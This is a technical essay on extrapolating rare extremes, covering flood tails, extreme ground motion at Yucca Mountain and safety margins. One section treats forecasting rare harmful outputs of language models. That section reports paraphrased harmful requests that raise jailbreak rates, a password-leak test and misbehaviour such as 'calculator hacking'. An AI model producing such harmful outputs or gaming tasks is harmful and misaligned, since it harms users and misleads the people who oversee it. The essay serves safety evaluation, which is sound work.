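Fifty years of data contain about fifty excesses, so the estimated shape has a standard error of roughly 1/√50, or 0.14. A test at the 5% level would reject a shape of 0 only about a third of the time if the true shape were 0.2, and less than a tenth of the time if it were −0.1. The three tails produce on average eight, seven and five floods above 2 units in fifty years, and chance alone often changes such counts by two or three. Narrowing the 95% interval for the shape to ±0.1 would take about 400 excesses, or four centuries of records. This is one reason the Bureau of Reclamation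 sets such short extrapolation limits for a single gauge and favours pooling data from many sites.

### Mixed populations

Even a long record can mislead if the floods in it have different causes. On the Gulf and Atlantic coasts of the United States, some floods come from ordinary cyclonic storms and others from intense tropical storms. The Bureau of Reclamation advises analysts to compute a separate frequency curve for each cause and then combine the curves, because the slopes may differ considerably.

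Consider a mountain river where snowmelt passes the threshold once a year, with a shape of 0 and a scale of 1. Rainstorms cause a flood above the threshold only once in 25 years, but with a scale of 3. The yearly rate of floods above y is

e^(−y) + 0.04·e^(−y/3)

For the snowmelt floods alone, the 10,000-year level is 9.2 units. With the storms included, floods exceed 9.2 units about once in 510 years, and the 10,000-year level is 18 units. But a 50-year record contains on average fifty snowmelt floods and two storm floods, so a single distribution fitted to all the floods mostly describes the snowmelt floods. There is also a 14% chance that the record contains no storm floods.

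The theorem still applies to this river, but only with a threshold high enough for storms to dominate. Storms become the more common cause of floods above 4.8 units, a level the river reaches less than once in fifty years on average. Separating the floods by cause is better, but two storm floods are far too few to fit a tail, so the analyst needs storm records from the surrounding region or evidence of older floods. The multi-segment earthquakes off Sumatra and Japan pose the same problem.

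### The shaking predicted at Yucca Mountain

Yucca Mountain in Nevada is the designated site for an underground store of American high-level radioactive waste. A seismic hazard study completed in 1998 concentrated on levels of shaking with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exceeded in any year. But the regulations required the project to consider shaking with an annual probability as low as 1 in 100 million, or 1 in 10,000 over 10,000 years (King, Coppersmith and Quittmeyer, 2004, *Bounding Peak Ground Velocities for Seismic Events at Yucca Mountain, Nevada*). Analysts therefore extended the hazard curves to these lower probabilities.

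Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues (2013), in *Extreme Ground Motions and Yucca Mountain*, a report for the US Geological Survey, give the results for a hypothetical outcrop of rock at the depth of the store. PGV is peak ground velocity, the highest speed at which the ground moves:

| Annual exceedance probability | PGA | PGV | Share of large nearby earthquakes that exceed this level |
|---|---|---|---|
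| 1 in 1 million | 3 g | 3 m/s | 1 in 10 to 1 in 20 |
| 1 in 10 million | 6 g | 6.5 m/s | 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 |
| 1 in 100 million | 11 g | 13 m/s | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 |

The last column follows from the low rate of earthquakes. The faults beside the mountain produce a magnitude 6.5 to 7 earthquake only once every 50,000 to 100,000 years. To estimate shaking with an annual probability of 1 in 100 million, the analyst therefore needs the level that only one in 1,000 to 2,000 of these earthquakes would cause, which is about three standard deviations above the median.

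Nobody has recorded shaking like that in the bottom row. A search of more than 100,000 recordings found one PGA above 2 g and two values of PGV above 2 m/s, the higher being 3.2 m/s. The search did not include a 2008 earthquake in Japan with a vertical acceleration of 4 g, but even this is far below 11 g.

Underground nuclear explosions produce shaking of 5 to 10 g and 5 to 10 m/s at close range. At the Nevada Test Site, near Yucca Mountain, they broke boulders about 5 m across from the cliffs. One explosion wore back a ridge by 2 to 4 m, as much as erosion does at Yucca Mountain in 200,000 to 400,000 years. Only scattered boulders lie below the mountain's steep face, and some have been there for hundreds of thousands of years. The comparison is rough because explosions send out a different kind of wave from earthquakes, but Hanks and colleagues report that most qualified seismologists consider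 the largest predicted motions physically impossible.

### How the study arrived at these values

*Report of the Workshop on Extreme Ground Motions at Yucca Mountain* (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2006) describes how experts modelled the residual variability in shaking with a lognormal distribution that had no upper limit. One standard deviation of this scatter typically multiplies shaking by 1.5 to 2, so three standard deviations multiply it by 3.4 to 8. None of the experts considered a cut-off, because it hardly matters at an annual probability of 1 in 10,000, and nobody showed them what their models implied at much lower probabilities.

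Scatter was only part of the cause. The workshop report also describes an analysis by Gabriel Toro, who found that cutting off the scatter at three standard deviations would make no significant difference, even at an annual probability of 1 in 100 million. Epistemic uncertainty explains this, because the mean hazard curve averages over all the experts' models, and an extreme value may be only two standard deviations above the median in a model with a high median or a large scatter.

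Suppose the scatter has a standard deviation of 0.57 in the logarithm, and the experts' medians vary around the same centre with a standard deviation of 0.5. The combined standard deviation is √(0.57² + 0.5²), or 0.76. The chance of shaking that exceeds the central median by more than three standard deviations of the scatter then rises about ninefold, from 0.13% to 1.2%. Although the experts' disagreement is symmetric, it raises the average probability of extreme shaking because models with high medians increase that average more than models with low medians reduce it.

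Late in the study, one of the seven ground-motion experts widened his uncertainty range, partly because rocks balanced near the site were evidence of weaker shaking than the models predicted. He widened the range in both directions, although that evidence supported only lower estimates. His models alone then contributed about half of the weighted hazard for peak ground acceleration and 30% for peak ground velocity at an annual exceedance probability of 1 in a million. A reviewer should therefore check whether the evidence for a wider range supports higher or lower estimates, since widening the range symmetrically can raise the mean even when the evidence supports lower ones.

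A much simpler calculation in the 2013 report suggests that the lognormal tail itself caused little of the problem. Hanks and colleagues assumed one earthquake of magnitude 6.3 or more every 30,000 years on the two main faults. They took the distribution of shaking from 125 recordings of comparable earthquakes within 15 km and adjusted it to the rock around the store. The median was 0.125 m/s and the standard deviation 0.70 in the logarithm. At 1 in 100 million a year, this model with no cut-off gives about 1.4 m/s, compared with about 11 m/s on the 1998 mean curve and less than 3.6 m/s on the median curve. The 1998 mean is therefore at least three times the median, because of epistemic uncertainty. Older ground-motion models with higher medians account for much of the remaining difference. However, the simple model leaves out smaller faults, and few of the recordings came from hard rock.

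### Limits from rock strength and source physics

Shaking has no maximum in the linear theory that seismologists normally use for waves in rock, because doubling the slip on a fault doubles the motion. Real rock cracks or crumbles when the strain becomes large enough, which absorbs energy from the wave. Pressure makes rock stronger, so the rock near the surface usually limits shaking to a lower maximum than the rock at the depth where earthquakes start.

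About 85% of the planned tunnels at Yucca Mountain run through a layer of volcanic rock full of gas cavities, which weaken it. Engineers crushed 19 cores from such rock, each 288 mm wide because smaller ones would have missed the cavities. Most failed at shear strains of 0.10% to 0.25%. The engineers then modelled waves travelling through the mountain to find the peak ground velocity (PGV) that would cause such strains. It was 1.0 to 2.3 m/s if the rock responds as a weaker material and 1.7 to 4.8 m/s if it responds as a stronger one. Computer simulations of the rock showed that failure would leave long cracks joining the cavities. Geologists found no such cracks in the tunnels, although the rock is 12.8 million years old.

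The intact cavities show that shaking strong enough to crack the rock has not happened since the rock formed, but not that it is impossible. If such shaking came once in a million years on average, about 13 occurrences would be expected over that time, and the chance of finding no damage would be about 3 in a million. If it came once in 100 million years, that chance would be 88%. The cavities are therefore strong evidence about the top row of the table and very weak evidence about the bottom row. Hanks and colleagues calculated that the mean hazard curve would have to be 2.7 to 18 times lower, depending on the rock's strength, for the cavities to have even a 5% chance of surviving.

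To estimate what cannot happen, the seismologist D. J. Andrews and colleagues simulated a nearly worst-case earthquake on the Solitario Canyon Fault, about 1 km from the site. They let the friction coefficient drop from 0.7 to 0.1 as the fault slipped, which released almost all the stress the fault could hold. The simulated fault slipped 15 m at the surface, more than twice the largest slip known for an earthquake of this type. They got these velocities at the depth of the store:

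| Assumption about the rock | Horizontal PGV | Vertical PGV |
|---|---|---|
| Never yields | 4.3 m/s | 5.8 m/s |
| Yields when overstressed | 3.6 m/s | 4.3 m/s |
| Yields, and a weak layer below the store compacts | almost unchanged | 3.1 m/s |

Other modellers ran simplified versions of the same earthquake with their own programs, and their results agreed well. Andrews had used a two-dimensional model, and velocities in three dimensions were only about 0.6 times as high. However, a fault with no friction while slipping could raise the elastic velocities by a third, so even this earthquake is not strictly the maximum.

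Hanks and colleagues take the limit to be a horizontal velocity of 3.6 m/s for rock that yields and a vertical velocity of 5.8 m/s for rock that doesn't. A reviewer checking a horizontal hazard curve should use 4.3 m/s for rock that doesn't yield. The 1998 mean curve passes 3.6 m/s at about 3 in 10 million a year, and everything beyond that point is inconsistent with the lower limit. But the report also finds the curve too high between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 a year, where shaking is far below any physical limit. Cutting off the curve at 3.6 m/s would not have corrected that error.

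### Truncating the scatter

A simpler remedy is to truncate the scatter, usually at two or three standard deviations, and treat anything beyond as impossible. At very low probabilities, the choice of cut determines the answer. At the two-fault site in Baker's example, shaking exceeds 3 g at a rate of 4.7 in a million a year without truncation. A cut at four standard deviations lowers the rate to 4.3 in a million, a cut at three lowers it to 0.7 in a million, and a cut at 2.5 lowers it to zero.

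The data give no reason to choose any of these cuts. Hanks and colleagues found that PGV values follow the lognormal distribution to at least three standard deviations, and they know of no analysis that justifies truncating it at any particular number of standard deviations. However, most of the values far above their median came from weak shaking that was several times stronger than the model predicted, so they don't establish that the same distribution holds for shaking near the strength of the rock.

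Truncating at a number of standard deviations also puts the limit in the wrong place, because a physical limit on shaking doesn't depend on the median. With a standard deviation of 0.57, truncating at three standard deviations caps shaking at 5.5 times the median. For a distant earthquake with a median of 0.02 g, this rules out anything above 0.11 g, although rock can transmit stronger shaking than that. For a magnitude 8 earthquake at 10 km, where the 1979 relation gives a median of 1.36 g, it still allows 7.5 g.

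PEGASOS, a later hazard study for Swiss nuclear power plants, required its experts to name a maximum for the shaking. They received the scatter from about 1,000 recordings, which showed no sign of an upper limit, and simulations of earthquakes with unfavourable combinations of properties. Hanks and colleagues wrote in the workshop report that the simulations mostly replaced an arbitrary maximum for the shaking with an arbitrary choice of the worst earthquake. The experts had to justify their maxima technically and found this difficult, so they tended to raise them as the study went on.

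### The probable maximum flood

Flood engineers have long used an upper bound called the probable maximum flood. Hydrologists estimate the greatest rainfall they consider physically reasonable for a river basin, combine it with severe ground conditions and calculate the runoff. Despite its name, the result has no stated probability. In *Technical Basis for Extending Flood Frequency Curves Beyond Current Consensus Limits*, a Bureau of Reclamation report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Neff and Wright (2022) state that the probable maximum flood has typically been the design flood for American nuclear plants on rivers. Swain and colleagues reported in 2004 that about two-thirds of Reclamation's dams could safely pass it. Engineers who treat the bound as a true limit can rule out overtopping at those dams without further study.

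Reclamation's statistical methods can give floods larger than the probable maximum flood, the supposed upper limit. Swain and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty in the methods and inconsistency between them, and they use the probable maximum flood as the limit in such cases. Neff and Wright described the same policy in 2022. The policy may well be right for most rivers, because a fitted tail contains no information about how much water the atmosphere can hold. But the conflict between the two estimates doesn't show which one is wrong. Hydrologists base the probable maximum flood on judgements about storms, and those judgements can be too low.

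Suppose hydrologists put the bound at 12 units for the river with three possible tails. With a shape of 0, the river exceeds 12 units once in about 160,000 years, so the bound changes little. With a shape of 0.2, it does so once in about 2,150 years, so capping the curve at 12 units replaces a serious risk with zero. Fifty years of flood data are rarely enough to distinguish these two cases, so evidence for the bound has to come from elsewhere, such as the physics of rainfall or the largest storms in similar basins. Traces of a single older flood above 12 units would refute the bound. A record with no such flood gives only limited support, depending on the record's length, as with the cavities at Yucca Mountain.

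A reviewer can also treat the bound as uncertain. If hydrologists are 90% sure that 12 units is a true limit, and the tail with shape 0.2 applies otherwise, the rate of larger floods is a tenth of 1 in 2,150, or about 1 in 21,500 a year. That rate may be acceptable for a particular dam, and the owner can compare it with a safety rule. The calculation also shows how much the rate depends on the hydrologists' 90% confidence in the limit.

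The Yucca Mountain project similarly derived eight distributions for its rock-strength bound from different assumptions about the rock, applied each to the hazard curve and averaged the results. The averaging accounted for uncertainty about the strain at which the rock cracks and the shaking needed to reach that strain. But the project still assumed that shaking stronger than any the rock had experienced could not occur.

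## Forecasting rare language-model outputs from small tests

A developer typically tests a language model on hundreds or thousands of queries before release, but a widely used model answers billions of queries a day. If 1,000 test queries produce no unwanted output, the true rate could still be 3 in 1,000, even if the queries are a fair sample of what users will ask, because a model with that rate would produce none in about 5% of such tests. At that rate, a billion queries would produce three million unwanted outputs. The developer therefore has to extrapolate to outputs too rare to appear in the test, as a hydrologist with fifty years of records extrapolates to rarer floods.

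### Elicitation probability

Language models choose each token partly at random, so the same query can produce many different answers. The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that a random answer to it shows a given behaviour, and it is often small but not zero. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of several models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely token, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When it gave 10,000 random answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

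Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to forecast failures that a test has not yet produced. They define Q(n) as the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds, and take it as the forecast for the worst of n queries. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score has no upper or lower limit, so a straight line through the scores can never predict a probability above 1. Jones and colleagues then assume that, among the highest scores,

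log S(ψ) = a·ψ + b

where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. In the language of extreme-value theory, this fixes the shape of the tail at 0. Their reason for expecting this shape is an analogy with neural scaling laws, in which drawing more queries and keeping the worst corresponds to training for longer. The analogy makes a straight line plausible, but only data can show whether a particular model has such a tail.

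### A worked forecast

Suppose a developer asks a model 999 cooking questions and wants to know how likely it is to answer in rhyme. No answer rhymes at first, so the developer estimates the elicitation probability of every question. The i-th highest of m scores gets an estimated share of i/(m + 1):

| Rank | Elicitation probability | Score ψ | Estimated share S | ln S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | −1.255 | 0.001 | −6.91 |
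| 2 | 1.5% | −1.435 | 0.002 | −6.21 |
| 3 | 1.0% | −1.527 | 0.003 | −5.81 |
| 4 | 0.60% | −1.632 | 0.004 | −5.52 |
| 5 | 0.50% | −1.667 | 0.005 | −5.30 |
| 6 | 0.40% | −1.709 | 0.006 | −5.12 |
| 7 | 0.30% | −1.759 | 0.007 | −4.96 |
| 8 | 0.25% | −1.790 | 0.008 | −4.83 |
| 9 | 0.20% | −1.827 | 0.009 | −4.71 |
| 10 | 0.18% | −1.844 | 0.010 | −4.61 |

With one answer per question, these ten questions would produce no rhyme 92% of the time. Fitting ln S to ψ by least squares gives a = −3.87 and b = −11.77. Setting S to 1/n and solving for the score gives

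ψ(n) = (ln n − 11.77)/3.87

and the forecast probability is e^(−e^(−ψ)):

| Number of questions, n | ψ(n) | −ln p | Forecast for the worst question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.25 | 3.51 | 3% |
| 10,000 | −0.66 | 1.93 | 14% |
| 100,000 | −0.07 | 1.07 | 34% |
| 1 million | 0.53 | 0.59 | 55% |

Each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p by 0.55, so −ln p follows a power law in n. Krajewski and colleagues used the same form for benchmark scores, with compute in place of the number of queries. The fitted line also gives the share of questions whose probability of producing a rhyme is above any chosen level. For example, about one question in 530,000 would produce a rhyme more than half the time.

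Jones and colleagues give no prediction interval and leave uncertainty estimates to later work. In this example the interval would be wide. Even if the fitted line were exactly right, the probability for the worst of 100,000 questions would fall between 24% and 61% for nine out of ten sets of questions. The slope is also uncertain because it is estimated from only ten scores. Its standard error is at least about a third of its value, and an error of that size would move the forecast from 34% to about 15% or 55%. The forecast is most sensitive to the highest score. If the top question had a probability of 6% instead of 3%, the forecast would be 53%, and at 1.5% it would be 25%.

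### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 kinds of harmful request. For each kind, a language model wrote 100,000 queries, and the team calculated the probability that the model under test would respond to each query with one specific harmful sentence. The models tested were two Claude models and their base versions. The team divided the queries into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared each forecast with the highest probability in its deployment set. The baseline was a lognormal model, which fits a bell curve to all the scores in the test set instead of a line to the top ten.

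The line's average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, against 2.4 for the lognormal fit, a factor of about 250. The line's forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, against 72% for the lognormal fit. The line's advantage was greater in forecasting the share of queries above a given level, where a small error in a high score becomes a large error in the share. The average error there was a factor of about 6 for the line and about 4,500 for the lognormal fit.

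The forecasts were off by a factor of 50 on average, although 72% were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. In many of these misses, the forecast and actual probabilities were probably both tiny, since the average absolute difference across forecasts was below 0.02. Low log error therefore matters most where the probabilities are high enough to affect a decision.

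In a smaller experiment that was closer to ordinary use, the team sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a relevant keyword. The deployment sets had 1,000 to 10,000 queries. The forecast's average error was 0.17 powers of ten, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the highest probability in the test would not rise in deployment. The forecast correctly predicted 75% of the cases in which the highest probability rose from below 50% in the test to above 50% in deployment.

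Increasing the test size from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the average error in the main experiment by 0.68 powers of ten. The effect of forecasting further beyond the test size is less clear. With 100 test queries, the error was 2.15 powers of ten for deployments of 10,000 queries and 1.33 for deployments of 90,000. Each kind of request had 100,000 queries, enough for only one deployment set of 90,000, so the longest forecasts had the fewest checks.

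None of these forecasts extrapolated beyond the test by more than a factor of 900. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues argue that this requires only slightly more extrapolation on logarithmic axes, but even on those axes it is twice as far as the longest forecast they checked. By comparison, the usual limit for extrapolating from a single river gauge is a factor of two.

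### A failure on real prompts

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude), although the deployment set of 2,050 prompts was only about eight times as large as the test set of 250.

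They trace such errors to three causes. The first is noise in the highest test scores, which on average makes a forecast from ten points slightly too high. This may partly explain why Jones and colleagues saw underestimates in only 34% of cases. The second is curvature, which makes the forecast too low if the tail is heavier than the line assumes and too high if the scores approach a ceiling. The third is a rare kind of query that the test misses, which makes the forecast too low.

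The direction of the error can change with the size of the test. For one score based on offensive words, the average forecast for a deployment set ten times as large as the test was too low with 1,000 test prompts but too high with 5,000 or 25,000. A reviewer therefore can't correct the forecast by adding a fixed margin taken from another test.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its scores follow the line more closely. On the toxic prompts, light training of this kind reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2. But training can improve the forecast while making the model less safe. In another experiment, where a model had to keep a password secret, training without a constraint against raising risk improved the forecast but raised the highest probability of a leak from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum recommend checking a trained model with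 measurements that the training never used.

### Which assumptions a reviewer can test

A reviewer with 1,000 test scores can check the line and its slope by repeatedly drawing 100 scores at random and forecasting the highest of the other 900. Refitting the line to 20 or 50 points shows how much the forecast depends on the choice of ten points, and fitting a generalized Pareto distribution with a free shape shows how much it depends on assuming a straight tail. The reviewer should also read the ten highest-scoring queries. If they are ten wordings of one question, the effective sample size is closer to one than to ten. These checks cover extrapolation only within the test, by a factor of nine in this example.

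They also can't reveal a kind of query that the test lacks. Suppose one cooking question in 20,000 is written in verse, and the model answers such questions in rhyme 95% of the time. A test of 999 questions has a 95% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 100,000 will almost certainly contain at least one. The worst question then has an elicitation probability of at least 95% instead of the forecast 34%, but the ten highest test scores are unchanged. As with floods that have different causes, the reviewer needs other evidence, and can get it by listing the kinds of query that users might send, testing each kind separately and estimating how common it is.

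The forecast also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they don't. Schwarzer and Niekum found that drawing the password test only from the mildest family of attacks, and the deployment set from the others, raised the squared forecast error from 3.1 to 13.8. They also proved that two distributions can be almost identical by standard overall measures and still differ by any amount in the tail, once the deployment is large enough. Showing that test queries resemble real traffic on average is therefore weak support for a forecast of the worst query.

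Developers with records of past use can test part of this assumption. The OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) had a new model write the next response in conversations that users had held with an earlier model. For GPT-5.4, the researchers compared the predicted rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour with the rates after release. The largest error was for a behaviour they call calculator hacking, which they predicted at 1.7 per 100,000 responses and later measured at 35.2.

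To find the cause of the errors, the researchers reran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. Any remaining difference from the measured rate came from the test environment, such as tools that behaved differently. Comparing this rerun with the one on older conversations isolated the effect of changes in what users asked. The environment caused most of the large errors, and without it the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is good evidence that old conversations can stand in for new ones when the behaviour is fairly common. It does not cover much rarer behaviour, because the study could detect new kinds of misbehaviour only above a rate of about 3 in 100,000.

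The assumption that users do not adapt is the hardest to test before release. Someone who gets a refusal can reword the request, so later queries are not independent of earlier answers. Angell and colleagues tested the effect of wording by having another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests; the paraphrases were not designed to defeat the safeguards. Rewording often changed the elicitation probability by several powers of ten. On a subset of 100 requests to Llama-3.1-8B, 11% of the original wordings produced a harmful answer within 100 tries, compared with 61% of the worst paraphrases. A reviewer can ask for tests like this, or for tests in which people search for failures, but neither measures how often future users will do so. After release, the developer can monitor the highest elicitation probabilities and update the forecast, as Jones and colleagues suggest.

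### Measuring elicitation probabilities with fewer samples

The forecast also needs accurate elicitation probabilities. Estimating a probability of 1 in 10,000 by direct sampling takes tens of thousands of answers per query, which is why Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of a fixed sentence. Angell and colleagues reduced the cost with importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version that produces harmful answers more often, sampled k answers from it, and corrected for the alteration:

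estimate = (1/k) · Σ h(x)·p(x)/q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if a language model acting as judge rates answer x as harmful, and 0 otherwise. The original model gives answer x with probability p(x), and the unsafe version gives it with probability q(x). Suppose half the answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and each harmful answer is 5,000 times less likely under the original model. The estimate is then 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. About 250 of 500 samples from the unsafe version would contribute to this estimate, while 500 samples from the original model would probably contain no harmful answers.

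The estimates generally agreed with direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The paper reports some estimates as low as 5 in a trillion, but the comparison used 10,000 direct samples per query, so it can't confirm estimates far below 1 in 10,000. If the unsafe version almost never produces a kind of harmful answer that the original model can give, the estimate will usually be too low, with no sign of it in the samples. The method also requires access to the model's weights.

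Angell and colleagues then used their estimates to predict the worst of a set of unseen queries. They pooled the 309 requests with 25 paraphrases each, 7,725 queries in all, and randomly assigned 30% to a test set and 70% to a deployment set. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that the worst of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n

The predictions were close to the results in the deployment set, but this task was easier than the one Jones and colleagues attempted. The deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set. The split was also random, so almost every query in the deployment set had paraphrases in the test set. Putting all the paraphrases of a request on the same side of the split would have made the test harder. The formula also uses the observed shares without fitting a tail, so for any τ above the highest test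 value, F(τ) is 1 and the predicted risk is zero, however large n is.

Importance sampling can supply the probabilities that a fitted tail then extends. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes using its own estimates this way. Other methods do not need an unsafe version of the model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift effort towards partly written answers that seem likely to lead to the rare event.

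In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use only a model's responses to estimate the probability of a rare event through a series of less extreme ones. If a tenth of prompts pass a first threshold, a tenth of those pass a higher second one, a tenth of those pass a still higher third one, and a fifth of those reach the target, the probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 2 in 10,000. They applied this method to excessively long and repetitive answers. The estimates varied substantially with the artificial distribution they drew prompts from, and they caution against reading the estimates as rates in deployment.

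Sampling methods like these can measure events that a fitted line could only reach by extrapolation, but they do it by making the model fail many times. Schwarzer and Niekum note that this could be dangerous if the failures are severe, and give that danger as their reason for studying extrapolation.

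## How conservatism is set

Even a careful extrapolation leaves a range of possible answers, but a designer has to choose one number to set the height of a wall or the strength of a pipe. Conservatism means deliberately biasing that number towards the outcome that is worse for safety. The Safety Directors Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a guide for the British nuclear industry, gives the example of an accident where the best estimate of a worker's radiation dose is 15 millisieverts (mSv) but the safety analysis uses 60 mSv. Engineers can set such a margin in several ways, each of which protects against different errors.

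### Percentiles, safety factors and worst cases

One way to set conservatism is to design for a high percentile of the prediction. For a magnitude 6.5 earthquake 10 km away, the 1979 ground-motion relation gives a median of 0.376 g, an 84th percentile of 0.66 g and a 95th percentile of 0.96 g. If the relation is right, one such earthquake in 20 produces more than 0.96 g. Designing for a high percentile protects against residual variability but not against an error in the relation. If the true median is 20% higher, one in 11 produces more than 0.96 g.

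A percentile also doesn't show how bad the cases above it are. A Safety Directors Forum guide describes 10,000 consignments of radioactive waste with an average activity of 0.3 gigabecquerels, a 99th percentile of 3.4 and a maximum of 29. An analysis that used the 99th percentile would leave out about 100 consignments, the most active of which has more than eight times the activity assumed. The guide suggests treating the most active 1% as a separate case, with extra protection if operators can identify those containers.

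A safety factor multiplies the estimated load, or divides the estimated strength, by a fixed number. It covers errors up to that size from any cause, including causes nobody has identified. The protection it gives depends on the uncertainty. If the logarithm of the load has a standard deviation of 0.3, a factor of two covers loads up to the 99th percentile. With the 1979 relation's standard deviation of 0.57, it covers them up to the 89th, and with a standard deviation of 1, only up to the 76th. A factor that has worked well in one field may therefore be too small in a field with more scatter.

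Engineers can also design for a worst-case event, such as the probable maximum flood. They then don't have to estimate how often extreme events happen, but they must identify the worst case correctly, and it may not be the largest event. Yu, Zhang and Labeau (2026), in *Integrated Safety Margin Quantification*, simulated pipe breaks of 3 to 8 inches in a reactor's cooling circuit. When only the low-pressure pumps were available, the fuel tended to get hottest after the smallest breaks, because the pressure stayed too high for the pumps to inject enough water.

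### Tolerance limits from 59 runs

A reactor simulation can have dozens of uncertain inputs, and no formula gives the percentiles of its output, so analysts draw a random value for every input, run the simulation, and repeat. From these runs they calculate a tolerance limit, a value that exceeds at least a stated share of all possible results with a stated confidence. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency, regulators typically require 95% confidence that at least 95% of results meet the safety criterion.

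A method named after the statistician Samuel Wilks gives the number of runs. Each run has a 95% chance of falling below the true 95th percentile, so the chance that all n runs fall below it is 0.95ⁿ. In every other case, the largest result exceeds the 95th percentile. The confidence is therefore

1 − 0.95ⁿ

which is 94.9% for 58 runs and 95.1% for 59. The number doesn't depend on the shape of the output's distribution or on how many inputs vary. Yu and colleagues varied 46 inputs and still needed only 59 runs.

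With so few runs, the limit can vary a lot from one set of runs to the next. For an output that follows a bell curve, the largest of 59 results is on average 2.31 standard deviations above the mean, while the 95th percentile is only 1.645 above it. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, warn that this can lead to overly conservative results. The largest result has a 6% chance of exceeding the 99.9th percentile. Using the second-largest of 93 runs gives the same confidence with a limit that varies less. *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools*, a Sandia National Laboratories paper, discusses when analysts need a lower-ranked result of this kind.

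The 95% confidence applies only to a single set of independent runs. If the true 95th percentile lies just above the safety limit, the design should fail, and one set of 59 runs will pass it at most 4.9% of the time. An analyst who runs a second set after a failure and reports the better one raises that chance to as much as 9.5%. Bounding rarer outcomes with the same confidence takes far more runs, about 3,000 for the 99.9th percentile and 30,000 for the 99.99th. Adding runs does not account for simulation errors that were left out of the uncertain inputs.

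### Mean or median hazard

An analyst with a hazard curve from each rival earthquake model still needs a single curve for design. At each level of shaking, half of the models, by weight, give probabilities above the median curve. The mean curve is the weighted average of the models' probabilities, so a few models with very high probabilities can pull it well above the median.

Suppose the rival estimates of an annual exceedance probability follow a lognormal distribution, and their natural logarithms have a standard deviation of σ. The mean is then e^(σ²/2) times the median and lies σ/2 standard deviations above it on the log scale. At σ = 1, the mean is 1.6 times the median and lies at the 69th percentile. At σ = 2, it is 7.4 times the median and lies at the 84th percentile.

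The gap is smaller when the analyst fixes the probability and compares levels of shaking. Let k be the steepness of the hazard curve on logarithmic axes, so that a 1% higher level has a probability about k% lower. If the models' estimates of shaking have a standard deviation of s in the logarithm, their estimates of probability have a standard deviation of k·s. The mean probability then exceeds the median by a factor of e^(k²s²/2), and taking the k-th root gives the ratio for shaking:

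mean shaking/median shaking = e^(k·s²/2)

Douglas, in *Capturing geographically-varying uncertainty in earthquake ground motion models*, takes this approximate formula from earlier work by Gabriel Toro. With s = 0.46, a value within the range that Douglas reports, it gives:

| Steepness k | Mean/median, probability | Mean/median, shaking | Percentile of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 59th |
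| 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 68th |
| 3 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 75th |
| 4 | 5.4 | 1.5 | 82nd |

Hazard curves usually steepen towards low probabilities, so the mean moves to a higher percentile as the analyst extends the curve. In *Valorization of probabilistic seismic hazard results in Finland*, Mäntyniemi, Malm and colleagues (2023) show this for a Finnish nuclear site. At an annual probability of 1 in 100,000, the mean is closer to the median than to the 84th percentile, and at 1 in 10 million it is closer to the 84th. A designer who uses the mean therefore gets a different degree of conservatism at each probability without choosing it.

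*Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments for critical infrastructure* (Aldama-Bustos and Douglas, 2026) covers thirty studies, nearly all for nuclear sites. The mean shaking was mostly 1.0 to 1.5 times the median, and often about 1.2 times. With a steepness of 2.5, a ratio of 1.2 in shaking corresponds to a ratio of 1.6 in probability. The paper also describes two sets of studies, from the late 1980s and early 1990s, of American nuclear sites. Their median curves were broadly similar, but one team had allowed for much more uncertainty, and its mean curves were significantly higher.

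The mean is sensitive to models that few experts believe. Suppose nine of ten equally weighted models give an annual probability of 1 in 100,000 for reaching some level, and the tenth gives 1 in 1,000. The median is 1 in 100,000, but the mean is about 1 in 9,200, and the tenth model contributes 92% of it. Halving that model's weight nearly halves the mean. OpenSHA's *NSHM23 Hazard Maps*, which show the 2023 American hazard model, carry a warning that outliers can dominate the mean, and include a map of the mean's percentile.

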